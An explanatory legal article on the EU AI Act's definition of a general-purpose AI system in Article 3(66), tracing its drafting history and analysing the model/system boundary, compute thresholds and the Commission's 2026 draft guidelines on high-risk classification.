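# The legal definition of a general-purpose AI system in Article 3(66) of the EU AI Act

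## The AI Act's basic terms and how the definition was drafted

Under Article 3(66) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI system is an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, both for direct use and for integration into other AI systems. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are the usual examples. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in June 2024. They amended it on 8 July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which did not change this definition.

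The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, did not use the term "general-purpose AI system" in its April 2021 proposal. Lawmakers added it later and spent two years disagreeing about what it meant and what legal consequences it should have. Most of that disagreement arose because the law regulates an AI system according to what the system is for.

### Duties that follow the intended purpose

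The Act borrows its method from European product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer decides what a product is for and checks it against the requirements for that kind of product before putting it on sale. The Act applies this method to AI through a handful of defined terms.

An *AI system* is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and works out from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. The *provider* is the person, company or public body that develops such a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and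 the employer who runs the program is the deployer.

The *intended purpose* is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. How customers actually use the system is not part of the definition. A separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Other definitions in Article 3 also depend on the intended purpose. For example, a system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider with no purpose in mind would have nothing to measure performance against.

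A system's purpose also determines whether it is *high-risk*, the class of permitted systems with the strictest requirements. A system can fall into this class in two ways, the first of which concerns products. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, *Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a system is high-risk if it is, or is intended as a safety component of, a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, and if those laws require a third party to assess the product before sale. AI that controls the brakes of a lift would be a likely case.

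The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, finds that the listed uses involve having the system judge a person. It might judge whom to hire, who gets credit or a benefit, whom the police should look at, or what grade a student gets. This describes most entries, though Annex III also covers critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system needs a documented risk-management system, data governance, human oversight, testing and a conformity check.

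All this assumes that the provider can name a system's use before selling it. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces the assumption to the White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission proposed to judge risk by sector and intended use together. The Commission was thinking of the kind of automated system that was then spreading, and its 2021 proposal had the same kind of system in mind.

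The concept of intended purpose does not fit a chat assistant. The same assistant can rank job applicants or write a poem, and its provider may have had neither in mind. CEE Legal Matters observes in *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the concept is a poor fit for systems with no specific purpose, and that it leaves open who is responsible when one ends up in a high-risk application. If such a system has no intended purpose, it is never high-risk, and the whole burden falls on whoever first puts it to a sensitive use, perhaps a small firm that did not build the system and cannot inspect it. If its purpose is everything it can do, it is high-risk, and its provider must meet the requirements for hiring, policing and lending before anyone can use it, even for harmless tasks.

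### From exemption to regulation, 2021 to 2022

The presidency of the Council of the EU rotates among the member states every six months, and its holder drafts the compromise texts. At the end of November, the Slovenian presidency put forward a text that included a new Article 52a (Council of the EU, 2021). In the accompanying recital, an explanatory paragraph without binding force, the presidency described general-purpose AI systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, video generation or translation. It wrote that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", a passage that Open Future quotes in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

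Article 52a followed closely from that premise. Selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who marketed or used one for a regulated purpose, or integrated one, modified or not, into a system with such a purpose, became the provider of a regulated system. The same rules applied to open-source systems. Under this scheme, the companies that knew the technology best would have had no obligations until somebody else gave it a purpose.

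France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, the French presidency deleted Article 52a and added a definition and three new articles, 4a to 4c. It wanted to divide responsibility more fairly between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who might use them. The definition kept the Slovenian idea of generally applicable functions, but classed a system as general-purpose if its provider intends it to perform such functions. The French also added that such a system "may be used in a plurality of contexts" and that companies may integrate it into many other AI systems.

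The Czech presidency revised the new title in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022) of 23 September. On 6 December 2022 the Council unanimously adopted its negotiating position, called the General Approach, which contained the French definition almost word for word.

That definition was very wide. It would have covered a transcription engine whose only function is speech recognition. It also stayed close to product-safety thinking, because it still depended entirely on the provider's intention, and the Council had only changed what the provider had to intend from a use to a function.

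### The Council's Articles 4a to 4c

The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a working table of 24 November 2023 that sets the institutions' texts side by side, contains the three articles in their December 2022 form. Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems had to comply only with Article 4b, apart from the Act's prohibitions, its transparency rules and a few other provisions. This held even where the provider marketed the system as a pre-trained model for the user to fine-tune. The Council had no separate concept of a model at this stage and treated a model as one form in which a system might reach the market.

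Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. To fit the rest of the Act to this test, the Council redefined the Act's central concept, intended purpose, for these systems. Where the relevant requirements mentioned the intended purpose, providers were to read "possible use" as a high-risk system or component instead.

The French draft had applied only some of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and accuracy, and had left out record-keeping and human oversight. It had also exempted small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b. The December text applied the whole chapter of high-risk requirements but delayed its effect. The Commission would first have to adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation,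 within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The requirements would not bind providers until those acts applied. Providers would then check for themselves that their systems complied, keep the technical documentation available for ten years, and give companies that built high-risk systems on top of theirs the information they needed to comply.

Article 4c offered a way out. Article 4b did not apply if the provider had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or the accompanying information. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider who learned of misuse on the market had to take necessary and proportionate steps against it, with regard to its scale and the seriousness of the risk. (The French had asked for action only on "statistically significant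 trends" of misuse.)

The reach of the rules depended on what counted as "sufficient" reasons to expect misuse, which the Council did not define. On a generous reading, every provider would have added a sentence to its terms of use excluding high-risk uses, and so avoided the rules easily. On a strict reading, hardly any provider of a popular assistant could have relied on such a sentence, because it has every reason to expect that some customers will use the assistant to sift job applications.

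Industry objected instead to what triggered the duties. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from systems that use it in high-risk areas. This is a fair criticism of Article 4b, because the Act grades duties by use and the Council was imposing them on systems that might never be used in a high-risk way. But a rule that applied only after a system was put to high-risk use would have returned the downstream firm to its position under Article 52a.

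### Parliament's two definitions

Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary records a vote of 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament separated two concepts that the Council had treated as one. It defined a "foundation model" as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It defined a "general purpose AI system" as an AI system that people can apply and adapt to many uses for which it was not "intentionally and specifically designed".

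Parliament's second definition classed a system as general-purpose if it could do things its provider had not specifically designed it to do, whereas the Council's test depended on what the provider intended. Parliament's test comes closer to describing what is distinctive about these systems. However, a provider that deliberately designed an assistant for tax advice, tutoring and many other tasks could argue that it was not general-purpose, because none of those tasks fell outside the design. Parliament also did not connect its two definitions, so a general-purpose system did not have to contain a foundation model.

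Parliament put the new duties on the model. Its Article 28b set requirements for foundation models in the law itself, whereas the Council had left the adaptation of requirements to the Commission.

### How the duties moved to models

Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final text of a law in meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, looked for a compromise. Its first outline, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (17 October 2023), praised the Council's work on systems and said it was very important to keep it. The outline also gave two reasons for regulating models. The first was that companies that build on a foundation model need information about it to make their own systems safe and lawful. The second was that the most capable models may have abilities that nobody yet fully understands, which could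 affect public health or, through mass disinformation, democratic processes.

Neither reason depends on an intended purpose, which probably best explains why it was easier to attach duties to the model. A developer can document how it trained and tested a model without knowing what a customer will do with it.

The October outline still proposed duties for providers of general-purpose systems. Those whose systems were widely used, with perhaps 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users, would have had to arrange outside testing and manage risks. Every provider would have had to state whether customers could put its system to high-risk uses. Providers that prohibited such uses would have had to detect and prevent them, while those that allowed some would have had to meet the high-risk requirements for each.

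By 28 November, the Council presidency had merged the Council's and Parliament's texts around a new term, the "general-purpose AI model", which it considered technology-neutral. In a further *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) from the Council of the EU, it reasoned that the two institutions shared the same concerns but had targeted different points in the value chain. Providers of such models would evaluate and document them, inform downstream companies, respect copyright law and summarise their training content, with further duties for models that pose systemic risks. The merged text dropped the special tier for widely used systems but kept its figure of 10,000 business users as a sign of a model's reach.

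One provision on systems remained, provisionally named Article Z. If deployers could use a general-purpose system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider had to name the high-risk uses in the instructions and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. In a footnote, the drafters planned a recital for providers who preferred to exclude those uses. These providers would have to tell deployers about the limits and build in technical barriers, such as having the system refuse certain prompts. This was much stricter than the Council's Article 4c, under which a written exclusion in good faith could be enough.

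The plans for models were still contested days before the trilogue due on 6 December, when Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* that France, Germany and Italy did not support the presidency's approach to foundation models. A *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) of that date added the words "significant generality" to the definition of a model, and they remain in the Act. Articles 4a to 4c and Article Z were dropped. In its notes, the presidency explains why duties for models were added, but not why the duties for systems, which it had wanted to keep in October, were removed. The duties on models serve part of the same purpose, since they ensure that companies that build on a model receive information. They provide nothing comparable for an employer who pastes a pile of CVs into a chat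 assistant.

| Text | What makes a system general-purpose | Where the new duties fall |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | It can perform generally applicable functions and has no intended purpose | On whoever gives it a regulated purpose |
| Council, December 2022 | Its provider intends it to perform generally applicable functions | On the system's provider, if high-risk use is possible and not validly excluded |
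| Parliament, June 2023 | It suits many applications for which nobody specifically designed it | On providers of foundation models |
| Spanish presidency, November 2023 | It is based on an AI model and can serve a variety of purposes | On model providers, with Article Z for systems |
| Final Act, June 2024 | It is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes | On providers of general-purpose AI models |

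The final definition drops the references to the provider's and the designer's intentions and depends instead on what the system can do. It also removes an ambiguity in the November draft, which described a system "based on an AI model that has the capability to serve" various purposes. That capability could have belonged to either the model or the system. In the adopted text it clearly belongs to the system, and the underlying model must itself be general-purpose. The mention of integration into other AI systems goes back to the French draft of May 2022.

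Because the special rules for general-purpose AI systems were dropped, such a system is high-risk only if it meets the ordinary test in Article 6, which still depends on intended purpose. This again raises the question, earlier posed by Article 4c, of whether a provider can avoid the high-risk requirements by excluding high-risk uses. The Commission addressed that question in its draft guidelines of May 2026.

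## What the definition requires and how a system differs from a model

To be a general-purpose AI system, a product must be an AI system, be based on a general-purpose AI model, and be able to serve a variety of purposes. Article 3(66) ends with a phrase about direct use and integration into other AI systems, which may or may not be a fourth condition. The Act's articles explain very little of this. Most of the detail comes from the recitals and Commission guidance, neither of which is binding.

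### When a model becomes a system

The Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models but not AI models in general, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out. It comes closest to distinguishing models from systems in *Recital 97*, under which models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further components, "such as for example a user interface". The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain the difference almost entirely by quoting the recitals and Article 3(1).

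A consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT meets all three conditions. It is a system because it combines a language model with a website and an app that let people type to the model. The model is general-purpose under any interpretation, and people use ChatGPT for purposes as varied as homework and tax questions.

Access to a model alone is harder to classify. Many companies sell it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, along with software libraries, downloads and physical copies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) repeat this. A company that sells only API access therefore supplies a model, and there is no general-purpose AI system until someone builds a product around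 the model.

An API is itself an interface, and commercial APIs often come with content filters, web search or a tool for running code. The recital gives no rule for how many additions turn a model into a system. Its example is a *user* interface, which suggests something a person can operate, but it is only an example. An API that only takes in and returns text is probably still a model, while one that also searches the web and runs programs looks much more like a system.

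Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the existing literature for a clearer boundary between models and systems. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Most of the official definitions derive from the OECD's work, and its revisions over the years made the ambiguity worse.

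Their own proposal, for AI based on neural networks, is that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus additional components, including an interface for processing inputs and outputs. This test is clearer than the recital's, and it seems to put filters, prompts and search tools on the system side. But it fits badly with what Recital 97 provides about APIs, because software that takes in text and returns the model's answer looks like such an interface. One could reply that the API is only the channel through which the provider delivers the model. The proposal has no legal force, and a court would start from the recital.

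The boundary between a model and a system can determine who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that the components they had added had drawn out the model's behaviour.

### The test for the underlying model

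Article 3(66) relies on Article 3(63) to define a general-purpose AI model, so any doubt about whether a model is general-purpose carries over to every system built on it. Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however it reaches the market, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the training data) but does not require it. It excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping before release.

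The Act's definitions do not specify how general a model must be to qualify. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the tasks a model must be able to perform, and instead chose a measure based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate either language (as text or audio) or images or video from text.

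The figure of 10²³ operations comes indirectly from Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. According to the Commission, training a model of that size on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. Compute also combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality.

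The criterion is a starting point, and the statutory wording still determines whether a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech meets the criterion because it produces text, yet it is not general-purpose. The same is true of a model that only reads text aloud or only composes songs. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently.

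The threshold was lower at first. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft, in which the Commission had proposed 10²². The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its reference models below 10²³ came from universities and non-profits that had trained them purely for research, and that it no longer thought them representative. It has reserved the right to change its approach again, perhaps by using benchmarks, but had apparently not done so a year later. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on 30 July, gives 10²³ as the current figure. (The law firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but they carry the date 18 July 2025.)

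The models behind the well-known assistants are far above the threshold, so the test matters mostly for small or specialised models. One example is ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, which Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) discuss in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. It can do many tasks within biology, but it generates no human language, so it appears to fail the Commission's criterion regardless of its training compute.

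Qureshi and colleagues put that compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, and attribute the figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The attribution is probably a mistake. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of training data), so one pass of the small model over the 771 billion tokens they cite would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. Their figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, may fail the compute part of the criterion as well.

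There is still a decent argument that ESM3 is general-purpose. Even the small version has more than the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98, and Article 3(63) does not require the "distinct tasks" to come from different fields. Qureshi and colleagues also note that Annex XIII, which guides the Commission in designating models with systemic risk, lists biological sequences as a type of input and output. On the other hand, Recital 99's examples of flexible content are text, audio, images and video, and the Commission's examples of models out of scope include one trained specifically to model physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues want the Act to cover ESM3 but conclude that it does not currently appear to do so in any meaningful way.

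On the Commission's reading, a drug-discovery tool that relies only on ESM3 is an ordinary AI system rather than a general-purpose one, even if laboratories use it for vaccines, industrial enzymes and diagnostics. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could read Article 3(63) more broadly.

A bundle of narrow models fails the same requirement. A phone assistant that combines separate models for transcribing speech, translating, recognising objects in photos and planning routes serves a variety of purposes, but it contains no general-purpose model. Recital 100 confirms this by treating a system as general-purpose when it can serve a variety of purposes "due to this integration", meaning the integration of a general-purpose model. The Act does not define "model", which leaves some room to argue that the whole bundle is one model, but that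 is hard to accept where ordinary software passes data between separately trained networks. So one assistant can meet the definition while another that looks the same to users does not, because their makers built them differently.

The Act also does not define "based on". Recital 100 refers to a model that "is integrated into or forms part of" a system, and the definition of a downstream provider in Article 3(68) includes companies that get their model from another company by contract. A product that uses another company's model through an API is therefore based on that model. The answer is less certain for a product that uses a small model trained on a large model's answers to do a single job. The large model is no longer part of the product, so the product is probably not based on the large model.

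### A variety of purposes

| | General-purpose AI model (Article 3(63)) | General-purpose AI system (Article 3(66)) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Wide range of distinct tasks | Variety of purposes |
| Generality | "Significant generality" | No separate requirement |
| Quality | Must perform the tasks competently | No express requirement |
| Integration | Into a variety of downstream systems or applications | In other AI systems |
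| Exclusion | Research, development and prototyping before release | None |

The Act does not define "task" or "purpose", but it defines a system's intended purpose as the *use* for which the provider intends it, so a purpose is most naturally read as a use. For example, summarising a CV is a task, while deciding whom to interview is a purpose that the summary may serve. A program that only transcribes speech can serve different purposes for courts, hospitals and journalists, and another program can perform a dozen tasks for a single purpose.

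The test for systems looks easier to pass. "Variety" suggests less than "wide range", and the system does not have to be competent, though one that is useless for a purpose can hardly have the capability to serve it. The missing exclusion for research matters only for a prototype system built on a model that is already on the market, because a system built on an unreleased prototype model is not based on a general-purpose AI model. A prototype system built on a marketed model can meet the definition, although most duties for systems begin only when the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service.

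Under recital 100, a system that integrates a general-purpose AI model is a general-purpose AI system only if it can serve a variety of purposes after the integration, so some systems based on such a model do not qualify. Some official summaries omit this condition. RTR, the Austrian media and telecoms regulator, explains that a general-purpose model becomes an AI system through additional components such as a user interface, and that the result is a general-purpose AI system. On that reading, every product containing such a model would qualify, and the definition's words about a variety of purposes would be redundant.

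A CV-screening tool can be based on a general-purpose AI model without being a general-purpose AI system. Suppose the tool accepts only a job description and a stack of CVs, and returns only a ranking. The underlying model could write poetry, but nobody using the tool can get it to. The tool performs several tasks (reading, extracting, comparing and scoring), but all of them serve recruitment. It may well be high-risk, which is a separate question under Article 6. If the vendor adds a chat window in which recruiters can type any request, the tool probably becomes a general-purpose AI system. The wider category of systems based on general-purpose models also has legal uses. The European Commission referred to systems "built on" such models when it proposed to centralise oversight in the AI Office.

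Whether a customer-service bot is a general-purpose AI system depends on what kind of instructions restrict it. If an airline's bot runs on a general-purpose AI model and the airline merely tells customers in its terms of use to ask only about flights, the bot's capability is unchanged, and a customer who wants help with a cover letter will get it. Article 3(66) does not depend on the provider's intention, so this bot is a general-purpose AI system.

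More often the airline restricts the bot with a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. The prompt is a component of the system, so the system's capability is fairly judged with the prompt in place, and the result depends on how well the prompt works. The bot serves one purpose if it reliably refuses everything except flight questions, but many if it also writes computer code whenever a customer asks. A bot might also answer unrelated requests only occasionally, when a user persists, and neither the Act nor the recitals indicate how often this can happen before the system meets the definition. A provider that wants to stay outside the definition would do better to limit what the software can accept and return than to rely on a prompt.

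AI agents take actions such as sending messages or running programs. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that an agent typically contains at least a general-purpose AI model and is an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says "typically" because "AI agent" is not a legal term and people use it for different things. Agents are not a separate category, and the ordinary rules for systems and models apply to them. The Commission does not say which agents are *general-purpose* systems. An agent that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, for tasks as different as booking travel and preparing accounts, clearly is one, while an agent that only matches invoices to orders is not.

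It is less clear how many purposes a coding agent has. Writing software could count as one purpose, or each kind of software could count as a separate one. The definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", which suggests counting narrowly, and that would give a coding agent a great many purposes. But the invoice agent might then have several too, one for each industry that uses it. The Act does not specify how narrowly to count. The most workable approach is to ask whether the uses differ in ways that matter under the Act, such as whom they affect and what could go wrong, but this is an inference from the Act's structure and no court has confirmed it.

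### Direct use and integration

Article 3(66) ends with the words "both for direct use as well as for integration in other AI systems". Read literally, "both" means that a system must be capable of direct use and of integration. A company could then take its chatbot out of the definition by offering it only in a closed app. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that, since the chatbot would be just as versatile for its users.

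Recital 100 supports the opposite reading. Under its last sentence, people can use such a system directly "or" build it into other AI systems. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission likewise writes that such systems can be used directly "or embedded". The "or" is not quite conclusive, because it could also describe the options for a system capable of both uses. A recital also cannot override the article it explains. Still, given the recital and the definition's purpose, the better reading is that the phrase describes two ways such a system may reach its users. The French draft of May 2022 also treated integration as something companies *may* do.

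The choice between readings will affect few cases, because even the strict reading requires only that a system can work as part of another. A developer can connect most software to other software, with or without an official API, and an AI agent can operate a chatbot through its ordinary web page. To rely on the strict reading, a provider would have to show that its system cannot work as part of another, which is much harder than showing that the provider does not sell it for that use.

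## When a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk

Although a system's capabilities make it general-purpose, whether it is high-risk depends largely on the use its provider intends. A chat assistant that can rank job applicants may therefore be high-risk or not, depending on how one reads the definition of "intended purpose" in Article 3(12).

### Three readings of intended purpose

On the narrowest reading, only the uses that a provider names count. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for particular things, and Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by what the provider's own materials specify. A provider that sells an assistant "for any task" has specified no listed use, so the assistant would not be high-risk. The wording supports this reading fairly well, because the definition refers to "the specific context and conditions of use" and "for any task" gives neither.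 But the result is awkward, because a company that honestly lists recruitment among twenty uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements, while a competitor selling the same software for "everything" would not.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper argues instead that the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose system, because the user decides what it does. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. This reading puts responsibility on the party that knows about the use, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". Lawmakers repeated that definition in July 2026, in a recital on safety components in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus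 on AI. Article 25 also counts against DLA Piper's reading. It covers third parties who *modify* the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so the system must already have a purpose. DLA Piper may well be right about who ends up with the duties in many cases, but Article 25 produces that result without any change to the definition.

The European Commission prefers a third reading, under which presenting a system for broad use includes presenting it for the high-risk uses within that range. For example, a provider that advertises an assistant for any office task has told customers that it is suitable for ranking job applicants. Sales material counts under Article 3(12) whether its promises are general or detailed. The argument is weakest where it treats a general promise as naming a "specific context". A provider that names no context has arguably accepted all of them,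 but a court could equally give "specific" its ordinary meaning.

Article 75(2), an enforcement provision that the Omnibus left unchanged, is some further evidence. It requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office when they have sufficient reason to think that certain general-purpose AI systems break the Act's requirements. These are systems that deployers can use directly "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". If only named uses mattered, it would be odd to pick out systems by what deployers can do with them. The purpose in this phrase also seems to be the deployer's, which slightly supports DLA Piper's reading, although the wording is "purpose" and not "intended purpose".

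This evidence is weaker than it looks. An authority might suspect such a system of breaking the transparency rules, which apply whether or not it is high-risk, or the provider might have named a high-risk use. The phrase also closely resembles Article Z, the November 2023 provision that imposed duties on a provider if its system had a single possible high-risk use. Article 75(2) is probably left over from that scheme. If so, lawmakers removed the duty but kept the clause for enforcing it, which hardly suggests that they wanted capability alone to make a system high-risk.

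### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission set out its view in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

An authority following paragraph 12 would begin with the provider's instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation. (Article 3(12) does not mention contracts or usage policies, though its word "statements" probably covers them.) It would ask whether these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and whether they consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. If the presentation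 is broad and the limits are missing, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk. DLA Piper describes this as effectively a presumption that the provider can avoid by taking clear and coherent steps to exclude those uses.

The Commission adds that this will be the case "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The words "in particular" leave it unclear whether high-risk uses must be feasible and foreseeable, or whether this is only the most obvious case. The distinction would matter for a broadly marketed image generator, which could hardly be used to score loan applicants, but it makes no difference for an assistant like ChatGPT, since it is easy to foresee that some employers will paste CVs into it.

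Under paragraph 12, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's presentation, examples or product positioning in effect promote those uses. The rule is harder to apply to a provider that excludes hiring in its terms but advertises the product for "any task" without mentioning hiring. The Commission wants limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials, so this exclusion is probably insufficient, but the paragraph gives no example of a sufficient one.

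Paragraph 12 does not require technical barriers, so it is less strict than the plan that accompanied Article Z. It also lacks the condition about expected misuse that appeared in the Council's Article 4c. A system therefore seems to stay outside the high-risk class if its provider excludes use in hiring everywhere, even if the provider knows that some customers ignore the exclusion.

The mention of foreseeable uses is the part that fits the Act least well. Two paragraphs earlier, the Commission acknowledges that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose. If a use became intended because the provider could foresee it, the distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse would disappear.

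Lawmakers also distinguished a system's intended purpose from what its provider can foresee when they amended the Act in July 2026. They banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent. A provider breaks that rule if generating such images is the system's intended purpose, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition would be largely unnecessary if the intended purpose already included whatever the provider could foresee.

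Paragraph 12 can be defended against this objection if foreseeability only limits the intended purpose and does not establish it. On that reading, a use falls within the intended purpose because the provider presented the system broadly, and foreseeability only excludes far-fetched uses that no reader of the advertisement would have in mind. The remaining uses are not misuse, because the provider invited them. This seems the best way to reconcile the paragraph with the Act, and the final guidelines would be clearer if the Commission adopted it expressly.

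### One chatbot with three sets of vendor materials

Suppose a company sells businesses a chatbot that can rank job applicants. The software is the same in every case, and only the company's materials differ.

| The vendor's materials | If only named uses count | If the user's choice fixes the purpose | Under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For any task at work", with no limits | Not high-risk | High-risk for a customer who ranks applicants | High-risk |
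| Terms exclude hiring, but advertisements show a recruiter shortlisting candidates | Probably high-risk | High-risk for a customer who ranks applicants | High-risk |
| All materials exclude hiring | Not high-risk | High-risk for a customer who ranks applicants | Not high-risk on account of hiring |

The competing readings of Article 3(12) differ most over the chatbot sold without limits on its use. Its vendor has never mentioned recruitment, so a court that required a named use would not find one. Under paragraph 12, however, that silence counts against the vendor.

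The case with contradictory materials is easier. The advertisement is sales material and shows the listed use, so even someone who counts only named uses would probably call the chatbot high-risk. The vendor could argue that its terms state its intention more formally, but Article 3(12) does not rank the sources. The example is realistic, since DLA Piper observes that many providers market general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

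Consistently excluding a use works only for that use. Annex III has eight areas, and a chatbot that the vendor excludes from hiring may still be offered for grading students or assessing a borrower's credit. To stay outside the high-risk class under paragraph 12, the vendor would have to exclude every listed use that its broad presentation would otherwise cover. If an employer then ranks applicants despite the exclusion, the employer may have become the provider under Article 25. With the other two sets of materials, the employer is only the deployer of a system that was already high-risk.

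### Objections and replies

The software industry thinks paragraph 12 goes too far. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). It wants authorities to consider acceptable-use policies and contract terms when they classify a system, and it asks for examples of sufficient limits. It also argues that providers often cannot see or control what customers do with a general-purpose system, so a customer who chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that other business groups share this concern.

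A general-purpose AI system that is also high-risk still meets Article 3(66), because nothing in that definition excludes high-risk systems. The claim about eliminating the category is therefore wrong if taken literally. BSA's practical point is stronger, because most well-known assistants are sold as useful for nearly everything, and under paragraph 12 all of these are high-risk unless their providers limit them.

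Dantas, who sits on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts that advises the Commission, replies that the industry argument misrepresents paragraph 12, and the text supports him. Under that paragraph, a capable system is high-risk only if its provider also presents it as able to do anything and fails to limit it. Dantas adds that providers can restrict their models, since they already train them to refuse requests for help with weapons. That comparison is less convincing, because a request to summarise a CV can be harmless in one setting and part of a hiring decision in another, and software often cannot detect which. But the paragraph requires consistent materials rather than refusals, so providers can benefit from it without solving that problem.

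BSA proposes that a system should not count as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Providers could easily meet this condition, which is weaker than requiring them to exclude high-risk uses. A provider could truthfully make that statement about any assistant, including one it was willing to let recruiters use.

Small developers have a narrower concern. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), from an association of small technology firms, asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow tool does not become high-risk just because the model underneath it can do more. Paragraph 12 already seems to address this, because a firm that sells a meeting-notes tool built on a large language model, and describes it only as a meeting-notes tool, has not presented it as broadly applicable.

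If the paragraph is kept, most providers will probably exclude high-risk uses, because making one chatbot meet the requirements for hiring, credit and policing would be very expensive. They would have to stop advertising to recruiters and schools, which is a real cost. But much of the legal burden would then fall on customers, as it would have under the 2021 Slovenian text.

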